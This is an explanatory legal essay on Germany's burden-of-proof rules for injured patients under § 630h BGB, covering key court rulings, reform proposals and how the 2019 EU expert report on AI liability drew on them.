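# Germany's burden-of-proof rules for injured patients (§ 630h BGB) as a model for people harmed by AI

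## Why did German courts make it easier for injured patients to prove their case?

§ 630h of the German Civil Code (Bürgerliches Gesetzbuch, BGB) contains special rules of proof for patients' claims against doctors and hospitals. Parliament enacted it in 2013, but the courts had developed most of its content over the preceding decades. Spickhoff, in *Die Reform der Arzthaftung im europäischen Umfeld*, calls German medical liability judge-made law of the purest kind, both before and after codification. The rules determine who loses when nobody can establish what went wrong in a treatment or whether a mistake caused the harm. People harmed by AI systems can face a similar difficulty, and an expert group advising the European Commission drew on the German rules in 2019.

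### What a patient has to prove

In Germany, patients can recover damages for medical harm only if the doctor or hospital breached a duty of care, intentionally or negligently. A patient who sues must prove the error, the injury and the causal link between them (Biermann 2013, in *Probleme im Airway-Management*), because each party generally bears the burden of proof for the facts that support its own legal position. The burden of proof decides who loses when a disputed fact stays unproven, so it matters only if there is a dispute. For example, if a patient alleges that nobody warned him of certain risks before an operation and the doctor does not respond, the court treats the missing warning as a fact without taking evidence (*Bayerisches Ärzteblatt*, the Bavarian doctors' journal, 2006).

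The standard of proof, meaning how convinced the court must be, is high. Under § 286 of the Code of Civil Procedure (ZPO), the judge must decide whether an allegation is true. Katzenmeier (2026), a professor of medical law in Cologne, told a Bundestag committee that, on the prevailing reading, the judge needs a degree of certainty that is workable in practical life and silences doubt without excluding it altogether. Scientific proof is not required and purely theoretical doubts do not count, but a probability slightly above one half is not enough. Kvirkvia (2025) points out in *Allocating the Burden of Proof in Medical Liability* that it would be enough in the United States and Britain.

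*VI ZR 34/03* (2004), a judgment of Germany's highest civil court, the Bundesgerichtshof (Federal Court of Justice), shows what this can mean for a patient. A woman came into hospital after a motorcycle accident in May 1998. The doctors found broken ribs, a broken vertebra and a broken shoulder blade, but missed a fracture of the pelvic ring. After a month in bed she started walking without crutches, and a day later she reported pain. The doctors examined her but ordered no X-ray. An X-ray revealed the fracture only in July, while she was being treated elsewhere. It healed slightly out of place and left a false joint, where the bone had failed to knit.

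The doctors clearly should have ordered the X-ray. But fractures of this type quite often heal badly even with faultless treatment, and the expert put the probability that the mistake had made no difference to the healing at up to 90 per cent. The patient had sued for at least €20,000. The appeal court in Braunschweig awarded her €3,000 for some weeks of avoidable pain and delayed healing, but nothing for the lasting damage. More diligent investigation would not have helped with that part of her claim. She needed to show how her pelvis would have healed with crutches, but nobody had given her crutches in time, so there was no such healing to examine.

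### Four ways of easing proof

German law has several ways to help a claimant in this position. The stronger ones require more of the defendant.

| Tool | What sets it in motion | What the defendant must do |
|---|---|---|
| Prima facie evidence | A typical course of events that points to a cause or to fault | Show a genuine possibility that things happened otherwise |
| Lower standard of proof | Evidence that makes the claimant's version more likely than not | Bring the probability back down to one half or less |
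| Rebuttable presumption | Proof of the facts to which the law attaches the presumption | Prove the opposite to the court's full conviction |
| Reversal of the burden of proof | A recognised ground, such as a gross treatment error | Prove the opposite to the court's full conviction |

Prima facie evidence requires a typical course of events, and illness and injury often don't follow one. Katzenmeier explains that the lower standard of proof in § 287 ZPO applies only to the further consequences of an injury, after the patient has proved to the full standard that the error injured her. Under either rule, she still loses if the judge remains undecided.

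With a presumption or a reversal, the defendant loses if the judge remains unsure. Katzenmeier writes in *Beweislast*, an essay on the theory of these rules, that the two have the same effect once they apply, because § 292 ZPO requires full proof of the opposite, not just doubt, to defeat a statutory presumption. How much a presumption helps a patient therefore depends largely on what she has to prove before she can invoke it.

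### From case-by-case relief to a fixed rule

The courts reserved their strongest help with proving causation for cases of gross treatment error, meaning a clear breach of established medical rules or knowledge that is objectively incomprehensible and that a doctor must not commit. By 1962 the Bundesgerichtshof was already applying the same reasoning to a swimming instructor, but in cases against doctors it wavered for a long time over how automatic the reversal of the burden of proof should be.

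In 1972, in a case about gaps in a patient's records, the court said the patient's proof could be eased "up to" a reversal of the burden. It later used the same formula for gross errors. Trial judges had to decide how much of the burden the patient could fairly bear, based mainly on how far the doctor's failings had obscured what caused the injury. Some scholars welcomed the flexibility. Others, including Katzenmeier, objected that nobody could tell which lesser forms of help the court meant, and that the formula made reversing the burden look like one of several remedies a judge could choose.

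The Federal Constitutional Court dealt with proof in medical cases in its decision of 25 July 1979 (BVerfGE 52, 131). According to Kvirkvia, it reasoned that courts must ensure equality between the parties, which may require reversing the burden of proof in some cases. This reasoning left open which cases those were and how a judge should recognise them. About 25 years later, the Bundesgerichtshof cited the same decision in support of predictability, saying that the burden must in principle be allocated before the trial begins and that a court may not simply change it at its discretion during the trial.

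In the pelvic-fracture case, the Braunschweig court had applied the old formula literally. It accepted a mere probability of causation for the weeks of pain, but refused to reverse the burden of proof for the lasting damage because the causal link was so unlikely. The Bundesgerichtshof rejected this approach on 27 April 2004. It held that a gross error capable of causing the kind of harm that occurred as a rule reverses the burden of proof on causation, even if the error does not make the harm probable. A judge who finds these conditions met may not grant a smaller concession instead. The court reasoned that litigants and their lawyers have to be able to estimate the risk of a lawsuit.

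The court kept a few exceptions, which the doctor has to prove. The burden stays with the patient if any causal link is extremely unlikely, or if the harm came from a different danger than the one that made the error gross. It also stays with the patient if their own conduct prevented recovery and contributed as much as the error to making events impossible to reconstruct. A 90 per cent probability against the motorcyclist did not make a causal link extremely unlikely, so it could no longer defeat her claim, and the court sent the case back to Braunschweig. The Bundesgerichtshof (2011) later confirmed that a gross error need not be the sole cause of the harm.

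The failure to order an X-ray was strictly only a simple error. The Bundesgerichtshof still reversed the burden of proof, because an X-ray would with sufficient probability have shown something so serious that ignoring it would have been a gross error. Trial judges also kept some discretion, since they decide whether a mistake was gross, based on the medical expert's evidence.

### Two justifications and their critics

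One argument for helping patients is that the hospital has better access to the evidence. It keeps the records, maintains the equipment and organises the staff, while the patient may have been under anaesthetic. Katzenmeier lists closeness to the evidence, equality of arms between the parties and the duty to create and preserve evidence among the recognised grounds for allocating the burden of proof. This argument is strongest when the dispute is about what happened on the ward. It explains why courts presume an error when a fully controllable risk causes harm. Such a risk comes from the organisation, equipment or staff rather than the patient's body, and the provider can and must exclude it.

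For gross errors, the Bundesgerichtshof also argues that such an elementary mistake widens or shifts the range of possible causes so far that it would be unfair to demand full proof of causation from the patient. The pelvic-fracture case depends on this second argument because the hospital had no hidden knowledge. Later X-rays could still show that the fracture dated from the accident, and the doctors knew no more than their patient about how the bone would have healed under proper care, but they had removed the chance of finding out.

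Katzenmeier reports decades of doubt about whether either argument explains why the line should fall between simple and gross errors. Simple errors also widen the range of possible causes, perhaps even more than gross ones, since they are less conspicuous and their effects are harder to trace. Patients also have no more insight into the hospital's affairs after a simple error than after a gross one. Critics add that a doctor's duty to avoid serious mistakes exists to protect the patient's health, not to preserve evidence for a lawsuit. They also find it odd that proof should depend on how serious the mistake was when German law does not grade liability by degree of fault, and some see a punitive idea behind the rule. Katzenmeier concludes that the court's stated reason hardly goes beyond an appeal to fairness, and he cites a federal judge, Dunz, who conceded in 1980 that he knew of no more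 rational reason.

The complaint about punishment is the easiest to answer, because the Bundesgerichtshof looks at the objective medical quality of the error, not at how blameworthy the doctor was. On the larger point, Katzenmeier defends the courts' freedom to adapt rules of proof to the parties' roles and need for protection, but he wants a firmer basis than fairness. He finds it in the doctor's duties, asking who increased the danger and who could control the course of events. He warns that if courts looked only at the patient's difficulties, the law of evidence would in effect make doctors guarantee that treatment succeeds.

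This is the better explanation. It fits the exception that applies when the danger that made the error gross is not the one that materialized. That exception would make little sense if the aim were simply to relieve uncertainty. But the explanation does not show why the reversal should require a gross error rather than a lesser one. Hanns Prütting, a leading scholar of the burden of proof, opposed the reversal in 1985 and has since accepted the result, though he still finds the justification deficient.

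### Beyond medicine

Courts have also applied each justification outside medicine. The Bundesgerichtshof relied on the argument from access to evidence in the fowl-plague case, decided on 26 November 1968. A farmer had his chickens vaccinated against fowl plague, and thousands died because the vaccine still contained live virus. He could prove that the vaccine was defective when it left the manufacturer and that it had killed his birds, but not that anyone in the factory had been careless. The court required the manufacturer to prove that it was not at fault, since it could survey its own production and the farmer could not. The farmer still had to prove the defect and the causal link. The Bundesgerichtshof reasoned similarly in a 2017 ruling on a riding stable. A horse in the stable's care had suffered serious and unusual injuries while running loose in the hall, and the operator had left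 it to a trainee with two months' experience there. The court held that the operator could have to prove that it had breached no duty.

The gross-error rule, which concerns causation, spread separately to other kinds of cases. In the 1962 case, a pupil drowned, and an instructor who had grossly neglected his supervision had to prove that careful supervision would not have saved the pupil. In 1970 the court applied similar reasoning to a hospital whose poor conditions had exposed a patient to an avoidable risk of infection. It refused to extend the rule to lawyers, whose mistakes do not usually threaten anyone's life or health. In 2016 it extended the rule to vets, although the law treats injury to an animal as property damage.

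In *III ZR 92/16* (2017), the Bundesgerichtshof extended the rule to a home emergency-call service. A man in his late seventies with several serious illnesses pressed his alarm button in April 2012, and for minutes the operator heard only groaning. The operator sent a security guard trained in first aid instead of an ambulance. The guard and a colleague lifted the man onto a couch and left. Two days later carers found him on the floor, paralysed on one side and unable to speak properly after a stroke. Nobody could say exactly when the stroke occurred, or whether prompt treatment would have limited the damage. The court held that anyone who grossly neglects a professional or organisational duty to protect life and health must prove that the failure made no difference.

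Katzenmeier thinks this goes too far. In his view, such cases lack the difficulty of proof typical of medicine, and the principle could extend to any contract, because § 241 of the Civil Code requires each party to consider the other's interests.

Six months later a local authority tried much the same argument in the Bundesgerichtshof's *Haftung für Badeunfall* (2017), case III ZR 60/16, and failed. A twelve-year-old girl at its bathing lake had somehow caught her arm in the mooring line of a buoy, which pulled the buoy at least partly under water. The lifeguards noticed that the buoy had sunk, questioned two girls nearby and asked a boy of 13 or 14 to dive for it. One lifeguard then fetched his swimming goggles before going in himself. The girl survived with severe brain damage. She had been under water for between three and ten minutes, so the lower court could not find that a rescue three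 minutes earlier would have prevented the damage. The Bundesgerichtshof held that watching over swimmers is a lifeguard's core duty, and that the effects of oxygen deprivation on the body are as hard to reconstruct here as in a medical case. If the lifeguards' failure was gross, the authority would have to prove that it had not caused the damage. The lower court had to decide afresh whether the failure was gross.

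That reply answers the first of Katzenmeier's objections well, at least for drownings and strokes, where the uncertainty is itself medical. Whether it answers the second depends on how strictly judges define a core duty. In *Pflichtwidrig unterlassene Erste-Hilfe-Maßnahmen von Sportlehrern* (2019), a case about sports teachers who had failed to give first aid, the Bundesgerichtshof again tied the rule to duties that specifically serve to protect life and health.

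## How does § 630h BGB shift the burden of proof, and where does it stop?

The Patients' Rights Act took effect on 26 February 2013 and added §§ 630a to 630h to the Civil Code. In its *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Verbesserung der Rechte von Patientinnen und Patienten* (2012), the federal government (Bundesregierung) explained that judges had made much of the essential law on medical liability, so patients found it hard to know and claim their rights. The government wanted to make existing rights clear and easier to enforce. It did not propose a general reversal of the burden of proof, and Parliament did not enact one. Patients still have to prove the error, the injury and the causal link, except where § 630h relieves them of part of that burden.

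### The five paragraphs

Section 630h is in the German Civil Code's title *Service contract and similar contracts*. Only the section's fourth and fifth paragraphs help patients prove causation.

| Paragraph | What the patient proves | What the court then presumes | What the provider can prove in reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fully controllable risk | Such a risk materialised and injured her | The provider made an error | There was no error |
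| 2. Consent and information | The treatment injured her | Nothing: the provider bears the burden from the start | She gave informed consent, or would have consented anyway |
| 3. Missing records | The record lacks a necessary major measure, or the provider did not keep the record | Nobody took the measure | Somebody did take it |
| 4. Unqualified staff | The person treating her lacked the qualification, and she suffered an injury | The lack of qualification caused the injury | It did not |
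| 5. Gross treatment error | The error was gross and in principle capable of causing this kind of injury | The error caused the injury | It did not, or a causal link is extremely unlikely |

An infusion pump that gives the wrong dose because nobody serviced it is an example of a fully controllable risk. The category is narrow. Heitmann, Gumnior and colleagues (2026) explain in *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Patientenrechtegesetzes*, a bill from the Green group in the Bundestag, that an infection caught in hospital does not automatically fall into it. A patient who alleges poor hygiene need not point to a specific lapse, and the hospital must then describe its precautions. But even if its account has gaps, the patient usually still has to prove the lapse and its effect.

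Under the rule on consent, a surgeon must prove that the patient agreed to the operation after a proper explanation of its risks, prospects and alternatives. If the explanation fell short, the surgeon can still argue that the patient would have agreed anyway.

When a record is missing, the court presumes only that nobody took the unrecorded measure, but this rule can combine with the rule on gross errors. Suppose a hospital has no record of the blood-pressure checks that a patient needed after an operation. The court presumes that nobody did them. If leaving them out was a gross error, the court also presumes that the omission caused the harm, whereas the patient has to prove causation if the error was ordinary.

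According to Heitmann and colleagues, judges treat an entry in the record as an indication that the measure took place and weigh it with the other evidence. The entry does not create a presumption that the measure took place. This can also hurt patients, because if the record describes a treatment that would have been a mistake, the patient may still have to prove that the doctor carried it out.

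The fourth paragraph would apply to a trainee who performs an operation without the necessary skills. The patient has to prove the lack of skill, and the hospital then has to prove that it did not cause the injury.

The fifth paragraph also contains the rule from the pelvic-fracture case on missing findings, such as an X-ray or a blood test that a doctor failed to obtain or preserve in time. The English translation of the Civil Code requires "sufficient certainty" that the finding would have called for action, but the German word *Wahrscheinlichkeit* means "probability", which is a lower standard for the patient to meet.

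### Keeping and seeing the record

Since patients must normally prove the error itself, much depends on the medical record. Under § 630f, the provider must create the record close in time to the treatment, on paper or electronically. It must contain everything medically relevant to present and future treatment, including the patient's history, examinations and their results, diagnoses, therapies and their effects, and consent. Anyone who corrects an entry must leave the original text and the time of the change visible. The provider must keep the record for ten years after the treatment ends, unless other rules set a different period.

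The current version of § 630g, the right of inspection, comes from the Bundesgesetzblatt's *Gesetz zur Änderung des Verbrauchervertrags- und des Versicherungsvertragsrechts* (2026). Providers must show patients their complete record without delay on request, and the first copy is free. They may refuse only to the extent that inspection would conflict with substantial therapeutic reasons or other people's substantial rights, and they must explain the refusal. According to the Landesärztekammer Hessen, Hesse's medical chamber, the right to a free first copy has been in the Civil Code since 6 February 2026. The Court of Justice of the European Union had already derived this right from data protection law in 2023.

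Neither section mentions the logs that hospital software keeps of each change to an electronic record. Heitmann and colleagues want the law to state that patients can have these logs too, because without them a patient may not be able to tell whether somebody later altered the record.

### A missed diagnosis and a loss of €200,000

Suppose a doctor negligently misses a tumour, and the patient's loss is €200,000. Correct treatment would have had a 30 per cent chance of preventing the harm, but nobody can find out whether it would have helped her. The table compares her position with that of a patient who had a 60 per cent chance. The last two rows show rules that reformers and scholars have proposed but that German law does not apply to this question.

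| Rule | Chance of 30% | Chance of 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary error, current law | €0 | €0 |
| Gross error, current law | €200,000 | €200,000 |
| Ordinary error, lower standard of proof | €0 | €200,000 |
| Proportional liability | €60,000 | €120,000 |

Both patients lose after an ordinary error, because the law requires the judge to be nearly certain and neither 30 nor 60 per cent is enough. Both recover full damages after a gross error, unless the doctor proves that correct treatment would have made no difference or that a causal link is extremely unlikely. A 70 per cent probability in the doctor's favour falls well short of that, and even 90 per cent was not enough in the pelvic-fracture case.

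Under proportional liability, the court multiplies the loss by the probability that the error caused it. If 100 patients each have a 30 per cent chance that an error caused their loss, errors caused about 30 of the losses, worth €6 million in total. Under current law, doctors pay nothing if the errors were ordinary and €20 million if they were gross. Under proportional liability, they pay the correct total, but the 30 patients harmed by the errors receive only 30 per cent of their loss. The other 70 receive the same amount for harm that the errors did not cause.

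### What the Medical Service found in 2025

The Medical Service (Medizinischer Dienst) reviews suspected treatment errors for Germany's statutory health insurers, at no cost to the patient. *Behandlungsfehler-Begutachtung der Gemeinschaft der Medizinischen Dienste* (Medizinischer Dienst Bund, 2026) gives its latest figures, for 2025. The reviewers examined 11,735 cases and found an error in 3,503, or about 30 per cent. They found both an error and harm in 3,098 cases, and concluded that the error had caused the harm in 2,700, or 23 per cent of all cases examined.

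Most of these allegations therefore failed at the first step, where § 630h gives limited help. Causation remained unclear in only 2 per cent of all cases, roughly 235 patients, and the reviewers ruled it out in another 1.4 per cent. The rule on missing findings may matter more in practice than its place at the end of § 630h suggests, since 575 of the errors involved a failure to obtain findings properly.

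The figure of 235 people a year does not measure how many patients the reversal of the burden of proof affects. The reviewers give a medical opinion, which a hospital can dispute in court, where the judge must be fully convinced. The statistics do not count gross errors separately or follow cases through the courts, and Germany has no central record of how many patients receive compensation. Medical chambers, liability insurers and courts also handle cases that the Medical Service does not review. The Medizinischer Dienst Bund warns that its figures are not representative and cites research suggesting that errors far outnumber allegations.

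### The dispute over reform

Parliament wrote the term "gross error" into the statute without defining it. Judges still use their own definition and depend on medical experts to apply it. In the example, the expert's view of the mistake can determine whether the patient receives €200,000 or nothing, even though the probability that the mistake caused the harm is the same in both cases.

Heitmann and colleagues doubt that these experts are always neutral, since most are practising doctors with professional ties to the people they assess. They also say that many experts do not properly understand legal terms such as "gross treatment error". Their bill would require experts to train further in medical law and disclose conflicts of interest, and it suggests choosing them at random or in rotation. But it would leave the selection rules to the Federal Medical Association, the doctors' own umbrella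 body, which is hard to reconcile with the concern about professional ties.

The larger proposal, made in 2021 by the federation of the AOK health insurers, would add a sixth paragraph to § 630h to lower the standard of proof for causation. Patients would still have to prove the error and the injury, but a court would accept that the error caused the injury if that was more likely than not. The legal scholar Gutmann supported this in principle the same year, in an expert report for the welfare association SoVD.

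Gutmann and others also argue that the lower standard of proof in § 287 ZPO should apply to whether the error caused the first injury. In ordinary contract law, a claimant has to prove only the breach of duty to the full standard, and § 287 ZPO governs whether the breach caused the loss. On this view, the courts treat patients worse than other contracting parties by demanding full proof of the first injury's cause. Katzenmeier replies that a doctor's duties in contract and in tort both protect the patient's health, so the same standard of proof must apply to both. An emergency patient may have no contract at all. He adds that Parliament took this view when it wrote § 630h. His reply is convincing as an account of current law, but it does not settle what the law should be.

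The Bundestag's health committee held a hearing on patients' rights on 25 March 2026, after a motion from the Greens. In his written statement, Katzenmeier called the AOK's wording a failure even as drafting. The wording repeated the general rule that patients must prove the error, which left unclear whether the presumption for fully controllable risks would survive. It also did not explain how the new standard would fit with the presumptions for unqualified staff and gross errors, which apply even when causation is unlikely.

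He also objects to the idea itself. Experts can usually estimate probabilities only roughly, and percentages suggest a precision that the evidence lacks. The difference between 49.9 and 50.1 per cent would decide the whole claim. He thinks it would be unfair to make the doctor pay for the entire loss on a probability of just over 50 per cent, so consistency would lead to proportional liability. He rejects that too, because some doubt nearly always remains, so hardly any patient would receive full compensation. He also fears that insurance premiums would rise, especially in obstetrics, and that liability would come to compensate people for exposure to a risk rather than for harm.

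The objection about thresholds is weaker than it looks, because current law also has a sharp threshold, between ordinary and gross errors, and experts can disagree about that just as they can about probabilities. Courts already routinely apply the lower standard of § 287 ZPO to the later consequences of an injury. Katzenmeier's concern about insurance costs is more serious, and the Medical Service's figures cannot resolve it because they do not show how many claims now fail only on causation. The reform would also not help the patient with a 30 per cent chance after an ordinary error.

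The Greens followed their motion with the bill of 7 July 2026, which meets some of the drafting objections. It has the judge decide causation under § 287 ZPO and expressly preserves the existing presumptions. Its explanatory notes are less clear. They state that doctors would owe damages only for harm they had more probably than not caused, whether the error was ordinary or gross. Taken literally, this would cost the gross-error patient in the example her €200,000. But the notes also state that the reversal for gross errors would not become obsolete, so a court would probably still apply it.

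The bill contains three further presumptions:

- If a hospital ignored official hygiene recommendations and took no equivalent precautions, the court would presume an error.
- If the record described a measure, the court would presume in the patient's favour that the entry was correct.
- If a doctor failed to disclose a recognisable error and this made the events much harder to clarify, the court would presume that the error had caused the harm.

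On 20 August 2026, six weeks after the Greens introduced the bill, the AOK federation (AOK-Bundesverband) was still pressing for reform. Its chair, Carola Reimann, urged the new health minister to take up the "forgotten" subject of patients' rights (*Reimann zur Behandlungsfehler-Statistik*, 2026). The February 2026 Act had changed only one term in § 630h, the German word for the patient's record.

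### When a doctor or hospital uses AI

§ 630h does not mention AI, so courts have to fit AI systems into its existing categories. Suppose a hospital's X-ray software misses a fracture, the doctor relies on the result, and the patient suffers lasting harm. The claim against the hospital falls under ordinary medical liability. The proposed AI Liability Directive would not have changed that, because a human made the decision after considering the AI's advice.

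The patient would first want to argue that the wrong output was a fully controllable equipment risk. The existing rules on medical devices, as summarised in slides by the medical lawyer Rütz (2017), support this only in part. Providers must maintain their devices, train their staff and monitor the equipment continuously, to a standard that reflects current medical knowledge. But they do not guarantee that a device will work without fault, and they are not liable for manufacturing defects that nobody had noticed. The Medizinischer Dienst Bund similarly notes that harm from a defective device is usually not a treatment error, because people who use a product properly must be able to trust that it is safe.

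For the X-ray software, these rules suggest that the outcome depends on the source of the mistake. If the hospital failed to install an update, fed in another patient's images or used the software for a purpose it was not designed for, the risk came from the hospital's own organisation and the hospital could have prevented it. The court should then presume an error. But even good diagnostic software misses some fractures. A hospital cannot prevent those misses by installing and monitoring the software correctly, so they do not fit the definition of a fully controllable risk. The patient may also struggle to find out which kind of mistake occurred, and she must prove that the risk was fully controllable before the presumption applies.

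Whether a doctor erred by relying on a wrong AI output depends on what a competent doctor would have done with the same output and the same patient, because § 630a requires treatment to meet the professional standards generally recognised at the time. If a missed fracture was plainly visible on the X-ray, or the patient's symptoms contradicted the output, the doctor should have checked. If accepting the output was objectively incomprehensible, the error was gross and the court presumes causation. As these systems improve, ignoring a correct warning from one could also become an error.

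The rule on missing findings may help patients more. Suppose software rates a patient as low risk, so the doctor does not order a scan. The patient has to prove that the scan was medically necessary and that it would with sufficient probability have revealed something that it would have been a gross error to ignore. The court then presumes that the omission caused her injury. She does not have to explain why the software was wrong.

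The fourth paragraph is harder to apply to AI because it concerns a person who was not qualified to carry out the treatment. A court might apply it to a doctor who used a complex system without training, but applying it to the software itself would require a loose reading of the text. For consent, § 630e requires the doctor to explain the circumstances that matter to the patient's decision. Using AI would probably be one of them if it substantially changed the risks of the treatment, but the duty is less likely to cover routine software that makes little difference to the patient.

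The most natural reading of § 630f is that the treatment record must include an AI result that influenced the diagnosis or treatment, since the section covers examinations, their results and findings. It does not expressly require the software version, the input data or the technical logs. A careful hospital would keep them anyway, and would note who checked the AI result and what they decided. If checking was a medically necessary major measure and the record does not mention it, the court will presume that nobody checked.

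That presumption concerns the doctor's conduct, so a missing technical log does not create a presumption that the software malfunctioned. The patient's right of inspection covers the hospital's record, not the developer's files. She also cannot rely on § 630h in a claim against the developer, because the developer does not treat her.

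## What did the EU's 2019 expert report take from German medical law?

People harmed by AI outside medicine have no treatment contract, so they cannot rely on § 630h. In March 2018 the European Commission set up an expert group to examine liability for new technologies, including AI. One half dealt with the Product Liability Directive. The other half, the New Technologies Formation, is called the Expert Group here. Its 16 members, mostly legal scholars, met ten times between June 2018 and May 2019 and studied cases including self-driving cars, drones and healthcare applications.

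The Commission asked the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies whether existing liability rules suited AI and other emerging digital technologies, and what to change if they did not. The group's recommendations had to stay within non-contractual liability, which covers claims between strangers. Its report, *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies*, appeared in November 2019 and was only advisory. *Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, a briefing by the digital security trade association Eurosmart, says that Dirk Staudenmayer, then head of the Commission's contract law unit, told a European Parliament committee in January 2020 that the report was not the Commission's official line.

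The experts found that existing law gave victims at least basic protection, but that complex and opaque technology could make a justified claim too hard to prove. For technology that moves in public spaces and can typically cause significant harm, such as cars and drones, they recommended strict liability for the operator, the person who controls the risk and benefits from it. Most other uses of AI would stay under fault-based liability, where rules of proof matter most, and producers would remain strictly liable for defects. Surgical robots would probably stay under fault-based liability too, since they endanger few people, who already have contractual protection.

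### Where § 630h appears

The experts cite § 630h in two footnotes. Footnote 49 gives it as an example of a legislator shifting the burden of proving causation altogether, which is slightly imprecise because only the fourth and fifth paragraphs of § 630h concern causation. Footnote 117 is more precise, citing the fifth paragraph, on gross errors, together with the Dutch *omkeringsregel*, or reversal rule. It supports a passage about countries that reverse the burden of proving causation when the claimant can prove something like grave misconduct by the defendant.

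The main text also draws on medical cases without naming Germany. The experts observe that courts in malpractice cases tend to expect evidence from the party who controls it, or should control it, and to make a presumption against that party if it fails to produce the evidence. They apply this idea to log files, the records a computer system keeps of its own operation. Elsewhere they suggest that courts might help victims of new technology as they have helped patients.

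German law is one of many sources the experts cite. Another is the English doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), which lets courts infer negligence from the nature of an accident. In *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell out of a warehouse onto a pedestrian, who did not have to prove that the flour dealer had been careless. The experts also cite the 2017 *Sanofi Pasteur* judgment, in which the EU's Court of Justice accepted a far-reaching French presumption that a vaccine had caused an illness. The court did so only because the presumption stopped short of a full reversal of the burden of proof, which the Product Liability Directive of the time did not allow. A rule as strong as the German one on gross errors would therefore have been unlawful in claims under that directive.

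The table sets the main proposals beside the German rules they most resemble.

| Expert Group's proposal | Closest German rule | Does the report make the link? |
|---|---|---|
| Presumption from missing or withheld logs (findings 20–23) | Missing medical records | Partly: it cites malpractice cases in general |
| Reversal after a breach of safety rules (finding 24) | Gross treatment error | No |
| Easier proof of causation (findings 25–26) | Gross treatment error | Yes: it cites § 630h, paragraph 5 |
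| Counting together all causes within one sphere (part of finding 26) | Fully controllable risk | No |
| Reversal of the burden of proving fault (finding 27) | The fowl-plague case | No |

### Missing logs

The experts want producers to build logging into their technology where the data would typically be essential for establishing whether a risk materialised, and where logging is proportionate. For example, a self-driving car should keep logs, but a talking AI doll should not, because it would have to record a child's conversations. If the logs are missing, or the victim cannot get reasonable access to them, the court should presume the condition of liability that the logs would have helped to prove. The defendant can rebut this presumption.

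In the experts' example, two self-driving cars collide and B is injured. The cars would normally have exchanged signals to settle which entered the lane first. B sues A, who refuses to disclose her car's data. The court presumes that A's car signaled B's car to go first but went first itself. If A's car had never logged the data, A might have to pay for that reason alone, but she could recover the money from the producer.

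The experts' presumption about missing logs is close to the German rule on medical records, since in both cases the party who should have the evidence bears the risk of its absence. But the experts' presumption is wider, because a missing log could establish causation, which a gap in a hospital's record does not do by itself. It also covers data that the defendant withholds, which the German presumption does not mention.

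The party who pays is different too. Unlike a hospital, which writes its own records, a car's owner has little say in what the car records. The experts' solution is fair to the victim, but it leaves the owner to pursue the producer, possibly in a second lawsuit.

### Breaches of safety rules

Under finding 24, a defendant who broke a safety rule might have to disprove causation, fault or the existence of a defect if the harm was of the kind the rule was meant to prevent. Suppose a hacker breaks into a home Wi-Fi network in a way typical of poorly secured household devices. If the victim shows that her internet-connected kettle did not meet a new cybersecurity rule, the kettle's manufacturer would have to prove that a different device caused the damage.

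The German rule on gross errors works similarly and is also limited to the danger that made the error serious. But a German patient needs a gross error, while the owner of the kettle needs only a breach. Requiring only a breach avoids the distinction between simple and gross errors, which German scholars have found hard to justify, but it also means that a small lapse could have the same effect as a reckless one.

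The experts considered the opposite approach, in which a company that followed the rules would be presumed not to be at fault or not to have caused the harm. They rejected it because the technology changes so fast that providers must watch for new threats themselves instead of waiting for legislators.

### Six factors and a delivery robot

Finding 25 keeps the general rule that victims must prove what caused their harm. Finding 26 allows courts or legislators to ease that burden after weighing six factors:

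- how likely it is that the technology at least contributed to the harm;
- how likely it is that the harm came from the technology or from another cause within the same sphere;
- the risk from a known defect, even if its actual effect is unclear;
- how far anyone can trace and understand afterwards what happened inside the technology;
- how accessible and comprehensible its data are;
- the kind and degree of harm, both potential and actual.

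The list does not include the seriousness of the defendant's misconduct, even though the experts cite the German rule on gross errors to support the list. The third factor comes closest, but it concerns a defect in the product, not someone's conduct. So the experts used § 630h as evidence that the law can shift the burden of proving causation, but chose different reasons for shifting it.

The experts also left open how much help the victim should get, because prescribing a specific measure might have interfered with national rules of procedure. Their approach resembles the old German formula of easing proof "up to" a reversal, which the Bundesgerichtshof gave up in 2004, and it makes outcomes about as hard to predict.

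The experts illustrate the second factor with a retailer's small delivery robot that injures a pedestrian. The robot may have been defective from the start, the retailer may have failed to install an update, or an employee may have overloaded it. But a hacker may have manipulated it, teenagers may have jumped on it, or a roof tile may have fallen. The first three causes are attributable to the retailer. If together they are significantly more likely than the other three, the retailer should have to prove that none of the first three caused the accident.

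Suppose the probabilities are 25 per cent for an original defect, 20 per cent for the missed update, 20 per cent for overloading and 35 per cent for everything else. No single cause is more likely than not, so the pedestrian could not prove any one of them even under a lower standard of proof. Together, the first three reach 65 per cent, but that total counts against the retailer only if the retailer is responsible for the original defect. If the manufacturer is responsible for it, the retailer's share falls to 40 per cent and this factor no longer helps the pedestrian against the retailer. The experts do not say which causes they attribute to whom.

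The German rule on fully controllable risks also depends on whose sphere the danger came from, but its conditions are stricter, and a patient with a hospital infection often cannot meet them. Under the experts' approach, a better than even chance that the germs came from the hospital could count in her favour.

### Proving fault

Finding 27 applies once the victim has proved that the technology caused the harm. The defendant should then have to prove that it was not at fault if establishing the standard of care and its breach would be disproportionately difficult or expensive for the victim. The experts explain that a user of AI can be at fault in deciding to act at all, using a tool for the task, choosing the tool, or operating and monitoring it. If no statute sets the standard of care, the victim must persuade the court what it should be before she can show that the defendant fell below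 it.

Finding 27 rests on the same argument about access to evidence that the Bundesgerichtshof used in the fowl-plague case. As in that case, the claimant must still prove causation, so the finding does not help someone who cannot show that the AI system harmed her.

### How AI victims differ from patients

An expert can judge a doctor's conduct against professional standards, but the report's experts admit that AI often lacks well-established models of proper functioning and that rules may take years to emerge. Without established rules, it is hard to call any mistake gross. The experts therefore rely mainly on safety rules adopted by lawmakers, and deliberately exclude technical standards that merely develop in practice. This makes the test clearer, but it helps victims only where lawmakers have already acted. The Commission did not propose its AI Act until April 2021 (European Parliament,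 *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, 2025).

The experts also propose that operators should have to choose a suitable system, monitor it and maintain it. When AI does the work of a human assistant, they would generally judge it by the standard for humans until it outperforms humans, and then by comparable technology. If a surgical robot makes a cut twice as long as a human surgeon would have made, the failure is easy to establish. If the cut is shorter than a surgeon's but longer than the best robot's, the court must ask whether the hospital should have bought a better robot, just as it might ask about an X-ray machine. This approach is workable for jobs that people also do, but offers less guidance where no human has done anything comparable.

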